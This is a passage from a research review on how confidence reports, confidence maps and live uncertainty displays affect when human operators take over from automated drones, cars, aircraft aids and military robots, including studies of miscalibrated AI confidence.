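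In this example, following random reports is only slightly worse than having none, and the main loss is the benefit that accurate reports would have brought. How much harm random reports did in the experiment is unknown, because the researchers left them out of their test of outcomes. This also leaves open part of the question from the truck study. Failures were clearly less common with informed reports than with no report, but the researchers did not test whether informed reports did better than random ones.

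### Did trust rise?

Reported trust did not rise significantly with informed reports. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly (one-sided p = 0.06 and p = 0.25, respectively). By contrast, ratings were about one standard deviation higher for the good driver than for the poor one.

The evidence for even this small rise is probably weaker than it looks. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after each set of four tasks, so 155 people with about eight tasks each would have completed roughly 310 questionnaires. But the test comparing the two drivers implies more than 1,100 answers. The analysis seems to have counted each questionnaire once for every task in its set. Correcting for this would roughly halve the test statistics and raise the p-value for capability to about 0.2, but the difference between the two drivers would remain large.

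Conlon and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have missed the effect because its questions are about performance, and participants may not have counted the robot's self-assessment as part of performance. In any case, an accurate report of "very bad" should make people trust the robot less on that crossing, so the lack of a clear rise in trust doesn't count against the reports.

*'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), a follow-up that October, again studied online participants in a navigation task. It found that confidence reports improved performance, helped operators understand when to rely on the robot and, unlike in the March study, increased trust. The two studies may differ on trust because of how they measured or analysed it.

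Israelsen and colleagues describe similar findings from a later study with real hardware, where participants could see the physical consequences of success and failure, so the effect is less likely to depend on using a screen-based game. But the hardware study, the truck study and both grid-based papers share researchers and a method of assessment, so they are not fully independent tests.

### Showing people the moments that matter

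Researchers can show people how a controller behaves in selected situations instead of giving them a verdict on the whole task. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues tested this in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) with neural networks that play a game or drive a car. They call a state critical if a few actions are much better than the rest. For example, a state is critical when the car in front brakes hard, but not on an empty motorway, where a small steering change hardly matters.

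Their software marks a state as critical if the network's estimate of future reward for the best action exceeds the average estimate over all actions by more than a threshold. If four actions have estimated rewards of 90, 88, 86 and 84, the difference is 90 − 87 = 3. If the estimates are 90, 20, 10 and 0, it is 90 − 30 = 60. With a threshold of 20, only the second state is critical.

A person who sees a sample of these states can look for mistakes. If the network chooses the wrong action, she may decide not to use the network. If the sample includes red lights but no pedestrians outside crossings, she may guess that the network doesn't treat those pedestrians as important, and be ready to take over when one appears. This is harder than reading a report, because she has to notice what is missing.

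Huang and colleagues first tried the idea on the video game Pong. They divided 72 Mechanical Turk participants among six conditions. One group learned only that the network won 95% of its games. The others saw sets of critical states that the researchers had assembled, either with no errors or with one kind of error. Participants then looked at six situations and said whether they would take control in each.

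A wrong action had the strongest effect on people's ratings. It lowered their trust and their willingness to use the network, and made them more likely to think it needed help. Leaving out an important state, or including a harmless one, had no significant effect on these ratings. Participants with those sets tended to take control more often in the two truly critical situations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

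Most people didn't take control in the harmless situations. But almost half of those who had seen the network act correctly in both kinds of critical situation still chose to take over in one of them. An accurate display therefore doesn't always prevent unnecessary overrides. When a mistake would be serious, a person may prefer to be in control even if the machine is likely to do well.

The main experiment used two networks that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. Network A crashed once in 700 time steps and network B once in 640, so their overall records were nearly the same. But B failed in some simple traffic situations that A had learned to handle. Each of the sixty participants saw both networks through either ten critical states, a one-minute drive, or randomly chosen states. They then looked at nine traffic situations, seven of them critical, and rated how likely they would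 be to take control.

Participants who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). Those who had watched the drive or seen random states were not. The difference in reported trust was in the same direction but was not significant. Across the critical situations, participants who had seen critical states also took control less often from either network.

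That result favours detailed information over a single figure, because the crash rates alone would barely have distinguished the two networks. But the test combined all seven critical situations, so it shows that people were more wary of the worse network, B, but not that they took over in the particular situations where it failed. They may have distrusted B everywhere. They also rated what they would do based on still pictures, and never had to take the wheel in time.

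Critical states help a planner recognise where a failure would be serious, while a confidence map shows how likely the controller is to fail. The handover rule in the section on planning uses both. The human should take over when p − h, the controller's failure probability minus the human's, exceeds M / F, the penalty for manual control divided by the penalty for failure. Suppose the controller fails 3% of the time and the human 1%, so p − h is 0.02, and M is 2. If F is 1,000, the threshold is 0.002 and the human should take over. If F is 10, the threshold is 0.2 and the controller should keep driving, although the confidence map shows the same colour in both places.

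Critical states also depend on the reward function engineers used to train the network. Israelsen and colleagues caution that the method is of limited use if that function is wrong or the network's plan doesn't cover all the critical situations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method puts a heavy burden on the user, who must know the task well enough to spot errors. An experienced drone pilot may spot them better than an online participant, at least in the kinds of flying she knows.

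### From one verdict to a map

The experiments with reports suggest that people change what they delegate when they see a simple statement of confidence. Whether they would do the same with a map depends partly on where the difficulty lies. Suppose the survey drone has two missions of 100 legs each. As before, the controller completes 95% of pasture legs and 40% of ravine legs, and the operator completes 80% of either kind by hand.

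| Terrain | Expected successes, no information | With one report per mission | With a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mission all pasture, the other all ravine | 160 | 175 | 175 |
| Both missions half pasture, half ravine | 160 | 160 | 175 |

In the first row, one confidence report per mission is enough for the operator to leave the pasture mission to the controller and fly the ravine mission herself. In the second row, both missions get the same report, an expected success rate of 67.5%, so she flies both by hand. She would need the map to divide each mission between herself and the controller. The truck study resembles the first row because participants made one choice for each delivery, so it provides no evidence about whether people can divide a mission well.

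A map also takes more work to use than the reports in the grid world, where participants had to remember only one sentence that already sounded like advice. An operator with a map has to find the relevant cells, compare the confidence they show with her own ability, and combine them into a plan. If she follows the map as readily as some participants followed random reports, she will also repeat its local errors.

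The reports may also have helped more because participants knew so little. In the grid world, most of the route was dark, so a person without a report could hardly judge its difficulty in advance. Real operators usually have terrain maps, weather forecasts and experience of the vehicle. The truck study is a better guide to their situation because its participants could see the road network, and the reports still improved their scores.

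Most participants in these studies had a few minutes of instruction and stood to lose only part of a bonus. Trained operators might use either kind of display differently. They may have a better sense of their own ability, which they need to make good handover decisions, but they may also have habits that a report doesn't easily change. The grid-world tasks were short, and Conlon and colleagues warn that a report can become outdated during longer ones.

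McGinley and Ahmed proposed a design that comes closer to a map. In their planned study, participants would decide whether to send a rover across the Moon to collect rock samples. The prototype screen shows a graph of likely results, lets the user try different standards of success, and draws the expected routes over the terrain. They expected users to lose less trust after a failure if they had seen why confidence was low, such as craters near the route. Showing the reason would be useful in a confidence map too, because an operator who doesn't know why a cell is marked low-confidence may take a crash there as a sign that the rover is unreliable rather than as evidence that the map was right.

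Researchers could adapt the grid world to test a map directly. Before each crossing, one group would see a single phrase and another would see a map of where automatic control was likely to fail. The live view would have to hide the debris, so that operators could learn about it only from the map.

The researchers would also need to calculate control proportion separately for different parts of the grid. Suppose debris affects 10 of the 30 moves, and two participants each make 10 moves by hand and leave 20 to the robot, so both score 0.33 for the whole crossing. One uses the map well and makes all her manual moves in the debris, so her control proportion is −1 there and 1 elsewhere. The other spreads his manual moves evenly over the route, so his is 0.33 in both areas.

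## Do live confidence displays in cars, aircraft and command posts lead to better overrides?

A live confidence display can warn operators while they can still act. Researchers have tested these displays with pilots, drivers and people directing military vehicles, and have studied them more than any other tool related to the pre-mission map. A live display can reflect events that nobody could forecast, such as a sudden gust, but it competes for attention with everything else the operator has to watch.

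Suppose intermittent gusts affect one in five pasture legs on the survey mission, or 16 legs in all. A live display would show 99% in calm air and 79% in gusts, where the map shows 95% for both. The operator completes 80% of legs by hand, so taking over on every gusty leg would gain her only 16 × (0.80 − 0.79) = 0.16 of a leg. If watching the display distracts her and lowers her success rate in the ravine from 80% to 75%, she loses 20 × 0.05 = 1 leg and would do better without it. But if the controller completes only half of the gusty legs, taking over gains 16 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 4.8 legs, which is more than the distraction loses.

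### Pilots and ice

Ice can make either the wing or the tail of an aircraft stall. Pilots recover from a wing stall by pushing the nose down, but from a tail stall by pulling back. Software that correctly identifies which one has stalled can therefore help a great deal, but a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an early test of such software, in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than pilots without one, especially if they had the command display.

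McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use a neural-network icing aid better if they could see how its confidence changed. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

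Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

A hypothetical example shows why the updates could help. Suppose the aid is right 95% of the time when its confidence is high and 45% when it is low, and each happens on half of the approaches, so it is right 70% of the time overall. If a pilot who is right 60% of the time on her own knows only the overall figure, she does best to always follow the aid, and she will act on a correct diagnosis in about 20 of 28 approaches. If she can see the aid's confidence, she can follow it when confidence is high and use her own judgement when it is low, which raises the total to about 22.

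This is good evidence for the value of confidence information, because both groups had the same aid and the researchers measured what the pilots did as well as what they believed. The overall reliability figure is much like a single pre-mission report, so the result supports the idea behind a map. But the pilots saw changes in confidence as they happened, so they didn't have to study them before take-off and remember them at the right moment. The aid also gave advice rather than flying the aircraft, so reversing a response is not quite the same as taking over from an automated controller.

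### Drivers who are doing something else

Unlike the instructor pilots, who were already flying when the confidence changed, a driver in a highly automated car may be reading or typing. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Automation transparency*, describe how drivers can trust the automation too much because they don't fully realise that it can fail. This makes them less aware of what is happening in a critical situation, and they drive less safely after an emergency takeover. *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction* starts from the same problem and notes that few studies had clearly shown that telling drivers about the automation's uncertainty helps.

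A driver who is busy with another task can easily miss a change on a display that she has to look at directly. In his doctoral thesis, Kunze (2019) therefore designed a display that drivers could follow in their peripheral vision. Drivers glanced less often to monitor the system and reported less effort than with his earlier visual display.

Fewer glances are an improvement only if drivers still notice when confidence falls, since a driver who has stopped checking the display also glances less. To tell the two apart, experimenters must check whether drivers take over in time and then steer or brake correctly. Kunze and colleagues therefore measured takeovers in their simulator study, along with monitoring, trust and workload.

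*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites interviews in which drivers had polarised attitudes to uncertainty displays. It also cites evidence that showing low confidence reduces drivers' trust and makes the system seem less usable. The fall in trust may be appropriate, but the lower usability ratings are more concerning because a driver who finds a display annoying may turn it off.

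The road and the driver's other activities may matter as much as the display. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Lars Kunze (not the Alexander Kunze who wrote the thesis) point out that researchers often study traffic, other tasks and the design of warnings separately, although all three affect how well a driver understands the situation when she takes over. A display that works on an empty motorway could fail in heavy traffic, where the driver has more to take in after she looks up.

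### Showing drivers where automation will end

A driver would have more time to prepare to take over if the car showed where along the route its automation was likely to end. At 30 metres per second, a car that detects roadworks 240 metres ahead can give her 8 seconds' warning, which is too short if she needs 12 seconds to put down her phone and understand the traffic. A preview based on a map of roadworks could warn her several minutes earlier, and she might then decide not to start a video call.

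The preview can't include a broken-down lorry that nobody has reported, and it may lead the driver to relax wherever the route looks clear. Suppose a long trip involves ten takeovers. The driver is ready for every takeover that the preview shows, and for the others only if she happens to be watching the road. Without a preview she watches the road half the time, and a driver who relaxes watches it only 20% of the time on stretches that look clear:

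| Takeovers that the preview shows | Ready without preview | Ready with preview, equally watchful elsewhere | Ready with preview, relaxed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 of 10 | 5 | 6 | 3.6 |

A preview that shows most of the takeovers helps even a driver who relaxes, but one that shows only a few can leave her worse off than no preview. An experiment can detect this danger only if it includes some takeovers that the preview doesn't show. The same applies to the green areas of a confidence map and the marked roads on General Motors' hands-free map.

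Designers have also combined a preview with a live display for drones. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a map by Fuchs and colleagues (2014) for operators of drone swarms. Dark shading marks the area a drone has already covered, and light shading the area it still has to cover. There is no shading where its battery won't last. A yellow line means the drone can reach the next point on its route but can't get back to base, and a red line means it can't reach that point.

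This comes close to a confidence map that updates itself, but it covers only one kind of competence. Battery life is also much easier to forecast than a neural network's mistakes.

### The Army's model of agent transparency

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have studied confidence as one part of a larger question, which is how much an operator should see of what a piece of software is doing and why. Chen and colleagues call this agent transparency and divide it into three levels:

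- Level 1 covers the software's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints that the software took into account.
- Level 3 covers the expected results, including the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is.

In an urgent situation, the operator may need to know only what the software proposes to do and what is likely to happen.

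Chen and colleagues also list what can happen when an operator accepts or overrides the software:

| Software | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Proper use |
| Right | Overrides and makes a wrong change | Disuse |
| Wrong | Overrides and makes the right change | Proper disuse |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse |
| Wrong | Overrides and makes a wrong change | Error |

A driver may be right to take over from a car that is heading for a barrier, but then swerve into the next lane. A confidence display can help her decide when to take over, but it does little to help her steer unless it also shows the traffic around the car.

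Confidence belongs to Level 3 of the model, along with forecasts. An experiment that adds all of Level 3 at once can't show whether the confidence or the forecasts made the difference. The Army's first experiments had this problem.

### A robot that travels with soldiers

The autonomous squad member is a small ground robot, simulated in these experiments, that travels with a group of soldiers on foot. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, asked 45 students to monitor it on a screen during six missions and answer questions about what was happening. The students couldn't control the robot.

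Each group of 15 had a different display. The first display showed the current state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications in green, yellow or red. The second also marked areas on the map that would help or hinder the robot, such as rough ground. The third also showed how much of each resource the robot was likely to have left at the end, and made uncertain areas fainter.

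The extra information in the third display made almost no difference to what participants understood. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, they answered correctly 86% of the time with the second display and 79% with the third. A test of six questions together showed no sign of a difference between these two groups (p = 0.98). The first group, whose display didn't contain the answer, scored 31% on the question about resources.

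Boyce and colleagues also measured trust before and after the missions:

| Display | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 54.6 | 52.7 | −1.9 |
| With helpful and harmful areas | 57.2 | 60.7 | +3.5 |
| With forecasts and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 | −1.4 |

Cha and colleagues conclude that adding reasons to the display improved trust, but that this benefit disappeared when the display also included forecasts and uncertainty. The evidence for this is weak. Changes in trust differed significantly across the three groups (p = 0.045), but no two groups differed significantly from each other. The second and third groups also finished with nearly the same trust on this questionnaire, so their changes differ mainly because the third group started higher. On another questionnaire, given only at the end, the second group rated three of the robot's four functions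 higher than the third group did.

In a second experiment, each participant used four displays, and the researchers added uncertainty separately from forecasts. For example, one solid square beside the battery symbol meant the robot would certainly lose one unit of energy, and an extra faint square meant it might lose a second. Compared with the two simpler displays, the display with forecasts improved participants' understanding and raised their trust. The display that also showed uncertainty didn't improve understanding or raise trust, and workload didn't change.

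Only a direct comparison of the two displays could establish that adding uncertainty reduced the benefit. A significant gain with one display and a non-significant gain with the other don't prove that the displays differ. For example, if understanding rises by 10 points with forecasts alone and by 8 points with uncertainty added, only the first gain might be significant, although the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

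Cha and colleagues suggest that participants may have used the uncertainty information to calibrate their trust. That is possible, but researchers would have to vary the robot's reliability to test it.

In a third experiment, the robot sometimes misinterpreted the soldiers' behaviour. When they lay down to crawl under an obstacle, for example, it might react as if they were under fire. Some displays gave more detail about the logic behind the robot's goal, reasoning and forecasts. Neither the detail nor the errors changed participants' performance, perhaps because the task was very easy. Participants trusted the robot less after it made errors. They continued to rate it as less reliable after the errors stopped, although this effect faded as it kept working correctly. They also became less confident in their ability to judge its reliability, and that effect lasted.

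None of these participants had to decide whether to override the robot. The experiments therefore test how people read a live display and whether they trust the machine, but not whether they take over at the right time.

### Choosing between two plans

In the Army's planning experiments, participants directed six uncrewed vehicles, two each for air, land and sea, in a simulation of a military base under threat. For every mission the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup, and the participant chose between them. Plan B was better in three missions out of eight, because the software lacked information that the participant had, such as a change in the commander's intentions. Someone who always accepted plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time.

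In the first experiment of *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not. Participants accepted more of the correct recommendations and rejected more of the incorrect ones, which is better evidence of calibrated trust than a rise in average trust.

In Cha and colleagues' study, performance rose when the display explained the software's reasoning. Adding forecasts, with some shading to mark uncertain ones, had little further effect on performance but raised trust. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have overestimated what the forecasts contributed.

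The second experiment separated the effects of showing uncertainty and showing forecasts. All participants saw the basic plan and the reasoning behind it. One display added forecasts, and another added forecasts and uncertainty. Hollow circles marked uncertain ratings on a chart that compared the plans, and uncertain vehicles looked fainter on the map. A text box gave the source of the uncertainty, such as the unknown condition of a road, and what the software had assumed.

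Participants did best with the display that included uncertainty, again accepting more correct recommendations and rejecting more incorrect ones. However, the significant difference was between this display, which also included forecasts, and the one with neither, so some of the improvement may have come from the forecasts. Participants also took longer to decide with the uncertainty display and found it the least usable of the three. They trusted the software's analysis most when the display showed uncertainty, but trusted its suggestions most when uncertainty was not shown.

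*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Barnes and colleagues, 2020) appears to report the same experiment, although it describes the three displays a little differently. With more transparency, performance and trust calibration improved and perceived workload did not increase significantly, but responses were slower. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which transparency likewise raised trust up to a point, but also showing uncertainty did not raise it further. Since the software was wrong in three of the eight missions, there was no reason to want trust to keep rising.

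The planning task made overriding unusually easy. A participant who correctly rejected plan A had only plan B left, so they couldn't override and then make the wrong correction, which is the last row of Chen and colleagues' table. On the survey mission, by contrast, an operator who takes over in the ravine still has a 20% chance of failing the leg.

### Confidence without an explanation

The text box in the second planning experiment showed how uncertain a plan was and also told participants what to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) separates these two kinds of information. Participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission with the help of automated advice, and the researchers varied transparency and confidence information independently. Transparency helped participants use the advice more accurately, but confidence information did not.

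One possible reason is that a confidence figure often gives an operator no grounds for changing her decision. Suppose the software recommends, with 60% confidence, a boat rather than a drone, and the operator has no other information. She should still choose the boat, just as she would at 90%. If the display shows that sea conditions near the harbour are unknown, she can check the weather report and may find a good reason to choose the drone. A confidence figure is more useful to an operator who can compare it with her own known success rate.

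Explanations can also fail to help. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on automation that runs a plant. Transparency helped people in the first two, where the automation worked on individual components, but not in the third, where it took over whole procedures and had its own separate displays. A robot or drone controller is more like the automation in the third experiment.

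The way a display shows confidence may also matter. Cha and colleagues describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz (2002) in which people had to identify objects as hostile or friendly from icons of a skull and a dove. Participants did better when only a blurred icon showed the uncertainty than when the display also gave a probability. Riveiro and colleagues (2014) found, using a prototype for air traffic control, that people needed fewer attempts to identify a threat when the screen showed uncertainty about its position and the sensor data.

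Cha and colleagues note that people give too little weight to changes near the top of a percentage scale. A fall from 99% to 95% means that the controller will fail five times as often. On a live display, an operator might ignore this fall but react to one from 55% to 50%, which increases the failure rate by only about a tenth. Counts would help too, because a rise from one failure in 100 attempts to five is harder to overlook.

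### Wildfire drones and a car that always stops

Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested a live risk display with ten certified drone pilots at NASA (*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*). Each pilot supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The four trials lasted about 15 minutes each. In two, one drone's battery drained too fast, and in the other two, worsening visibility affected all the drones.

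Each pilot had two trials with an assistant that displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and a graph of its changes over the last four minutes. The score was green below 50, yellow from 50 to 79 and red from 80. Once the score reached 50, the assistant also recommended an action, such as landing every drone. Pilots could ask why the risk had changed, and they could accept the recommendation or choose something else. In the other trials, they had to notice the problem and choose an action themselves.

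Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant differences in performance, workload, situational awareness or trust between pilots with and without the assistant. Average trust on a five-point scale was 4.55 with the assistant and 4.33 without it. The pilots seemed to prefer having the assistant.

This result leaves open whether risk displays help trained operators. With ten pilots, a comparison between the two modes would have had an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it was about as large as the standard deviation of the pilots' individual changes. Workload was low even without the assistant, so the assistant could not have reduced it much. Dulchinos and colleagues describe the work as exploratory. Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, since it could have come from the recommendations rather than the risk score.

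The risk score also didn't correspond directly to a success rate, so a pilot couldn't compare it with her own. The researchers scripted its changes in advance, and it combined several dangers, including injury, the loss of a drone, running out of time and too much work for the pilot.

Luo and colleagues tested a confidence display on the outside of a self-driving car. In virtual reality, 26 pedestrians crossed a road in front of a car that projected a green zebra crossing when it gave way. In some trials, a screen on the front of the car showed that the car had detected a pedestrian, with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In others, how smoothly the car slowed down indicated its confidence. Participants preferred the percentages and found them easier to understand than the car's movements. They also viewed the car more positively when it showed high confidence.

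The researchers chose the 20% and 90% confidence figures themselves, and the car stopped every time. Participants who trusted it less at 20% responded sensibly to the number, but this made them no safer. A test of trust calibration would need cars that sometimes failed to stop, and did so more often at 20% than at 90%. Pedestrians also can't take control of the car, though a similar experiment could measure whether they wait on the kerb.

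### Why the results differ

Experiments on live displays give confidence information a different role in each task, which may explain much of the disagreement:

| Experiment | What came with the confidence information | What participants could do |
|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter, icing | Nothing else | Change how they flew |
| Boyce and colleagues, squad robot | Forecasts of its resources | Answer questions |
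| Cha and colleagues, second planning experiment | The source of the uncertainty | Switch to plan B |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, choice of vehicle | Nothing in one condition, explanations in another | Reject the advice |
| Dulchinos and colleagues, wildfire | Recommended actions | Choose another action |

Cha and colleagues attribute the difference between the Army's two sets of experiments to the time available. The squad robot's display had to make sense at a glance because soldiers may come under attack, and information about uncertainty was of little use for such quick decisions. In the planning task, participants had two minutes for each mission and could look up whatever the software was unsure about. This explanation would favour a pre-mission map, which an operator can study at her desk.

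Time can't be the whole explanation, because the pilots in the icing experiment also had to act quickly and still benefited. They had only one changing quantity to follow, and it concerned a diagnosis they could check against the aircraft's behaviour. They were also experienced instructors with a workable alternative to the aid's advice. The students watching the squad robot had to keep track of several resources and map symbols, and they couldn't affect the mission.

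Whether a display helps also depends on which outcome is measured. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara's review for Australia's defence department, covers performance, response time, awareness of the situation, usability and workload. A display can improve some of these and worsen others. In the second planning experiment, the display that produced the best decisions was also the slowest and the least usable. A mission planner can take a few extra seconds to make a better choice, but a driver approaching roadworks may not have them.

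To isolate the value of live information, researchers could give every operator the same confidence map before the mission and update it in flight for only half of them. On the survey mission, both groups should take over in the ravine. If the controller did badly in gusts, only the group with the live display would have reason to take over on gusty pasture legs, and researchers could count how often they did so in time. They would also have to compare the two groups' manual flying in the ravine to see whether watching the live display made it worse.

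## What do people do when the stated confidence is wrong?

An operator who follows a confidence map faithfully will trust the controller the right amount only if the map is accurate. In Conlon and colleagues' grid world, people tended to follow even random confidence reports. A real map can be just as wrong if, for example, the simulator used to make it leaves out the trees.

Suppose the survey drone's operator has no map. The wooded ravine looks difficult, so she flies those 20 legs by hand, leaves the pasture to the controller, and can expect to complete 92 legs. Engineers then give her a map that shows 95% confidence everywhere. If she follows it and hands over every leg, she can expect to complete 84. If she ignores it on half of the ravine legs, she can expect to complete 88. An experimenter who measured only how closely she followed the map would rate her highest when she completed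 the fewest legs.

Small errors do much less damage. If a map overstates every cell by 10 points, an operator who completes 80% of legs by hand will wrongly hand over only the cells where the controller's true rate is between 70% and 80%. Each wrong handover reduces the expected number of completed legs by at most 0.1, compared with 0.4 in the ravine, where the map is 55 points too high.

### Ten points too high or too low

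Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people respond when an AI's stated confidence is 10 percentage points too low or too high. Participants first judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Each group had 42 people, who did 10 practice tasks and then 30 more, without learning the correct answers to any of them.

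A second experiment with 126 new participants used the same three versions of the AI. This time the researchers told people before the practice tasks whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also gave feedback during practice, but not in the 30 tasks that followed.

| Average stated confidence | Adopted the AI's answer | Adopted it when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy over first answers |
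|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no warning | 40% | 30% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, no warning | 57% | 28% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, no warning | 70% | 41% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, with warning and feedback | 45% | 32% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, told it was well calibrated, with feedback | 59% | 29% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, with warning and feedback | 46% | 32% | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, overstated and understated confidence both reduced the benefit of the AI's advice by almost half. People adopted more wrong answers when confidence was overstated and rejected more correct ones when it was understated. This was sensible given the confidence they saw, because they were right about 65% of the time on their own. A stated confidence of 60% made the AI look less accurate than they were, and 80% made it look more accurate.

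Few people noticed that the AI's stated confidence was wrong. When asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 29% recognised the underconfident version and 26% the overconfident one, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Most thought the AI's confidence was about right, and reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

They could hardly have known that the stated confidence was wrong, because they never learned which answers were correct. Feedback on ten tasks would not have been enough either, because an AI that really was right 80% of the time would still get seven or fewer out of ten about a third of the time. Checking a map for a 10-point error is just as slow, and the test of a single cell described earlier needed about 86 flights.

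### What warnings did

With the warning and feedback, about three-quarters of participants correctly identified the error. People using the overconfident AI adopted fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its correct ones, and their accuracy did not improve significantly more than it did without the warning.

Participants warned that the AI was underconfident should have accepted more of its advice, since it was more accurate than its stated confidence implied. Adoption rose by only four points, which could easily be chance, and trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. People seem to have taken the warning as a criticism of the AI in general, though its answers were as good as before.

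The example the researchers used to explain overconfidence may have contributed. It described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the real gap was 10 points. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a stated 80% would get 60%. That is below the participants' own average, so they would have good reason to reject the advice. Feedback on the AI's accuracy in practice should have corrected this, but ten tasks may not have been enough to convince people.

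The comparison between experiments is also limited because Li and colleagues recruited the two sets of participants separately and introduced the warning and the feedback together, so it isn't clear which of them changed behaviour. Still, the results suggest that a general warning such as "this map is optimistic" is a poor remedy. If engineers know that the map is 10 points too high, they can lower its values instead. If only the ravine is wrong, a warning about the whole map may lead the operator to fly by hand unnecessarily over pasture.

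### When the display changes the operator's view of herself

A confidence display can distort operators' estimates of their own success rate even when it states the controller's success rate accurately. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and stated their confidence in each of their answers. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was close to perfectly calibrated.

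While people worked with the AI, their average self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence of 80%. The effect weakened but persisted after the AI was removed. Accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made their calibration worse. Before working with the AI, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). Afterwards, there was no significant relationship between accuracy and confidence.

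Telling people after each answer whether they had been right weakened the effect. With this feedback, their confidence after the AI was removed was not significantly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. All participants worked with the AI, so the experiment can't show how much their confidence would have changed through practice alone.

A mostly green map might likewise lead the survey operator to believe that she completes 90% of legs when she actually completes 80%. She would then fly the sixteen cells of scattered trees by hand. The controller completes 87% of legs there, so she would complete about 1.1 fewer legs than it would, even though every colour on the map was correct. Her employer can avoid this by taking her success rate from flight logs instead of asking her to estimate it.

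### Practice with feedback

People can learn to correct a misleading confidence figure if they see enough outcomes. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots and its confidence in that judgement. Participants then judged whether the AI was right. Both colours had the same number of dots, so the confidence figure was their only clue. They saw the outcome after each of 50 trials.

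| Stated confidence | Correct in the first 10 trials | Correct in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that turns the stated confidence c into the participant's own estimate v:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between the estimate and the outcome. In the group shown confidence figures that were too high, b fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, and w rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. At the start, participants read a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 80% as 80%. By the end, they read 50% as 13% and 80% as 88%. They had learned to distrust middling figures without dismissing high ones, an effect the warnings in the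 photograph experiment did not have.

Participants had much more trouble when confidence was reversed, so that high figures meant the AI was probably wrong. In the last 20 trials, 44% of this group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of each of the other groups. An operator who reads a map's colour scale backwards faces a similar problem, and practice may not correct it.

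The experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.998, compared with 0.83 for the accurate survey map. Whatever they answered, participants also learned whether the AI was right, whereas the drone operator sees how the controller performs only on the legs she gives it.

That difference makes some errors easier to discover than others. If the map shows 95% in the ravine but the controller completes only 40% of legs there, she hands those legs over and soon sees failures. The controller will fail at least two of the first three about 65% of the time, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the map were right. But if the map shows 40% where the controller completes 95%, she flies those legs herself and never learns that the map is wrong. Training flights in a simulator could show her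 what the controller would have done, provided that the simulator doesn't share the map's mistake.

With experience, people also corrected for overstated reliability better than for understated reliability in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*. Participants used automation that was 75% reliable, after being told it was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. One experiment lasted two days and another lasted four. After the first day, those told 90% judged the reliability about correctly, while those told 60% continued to underestimate it until the end.

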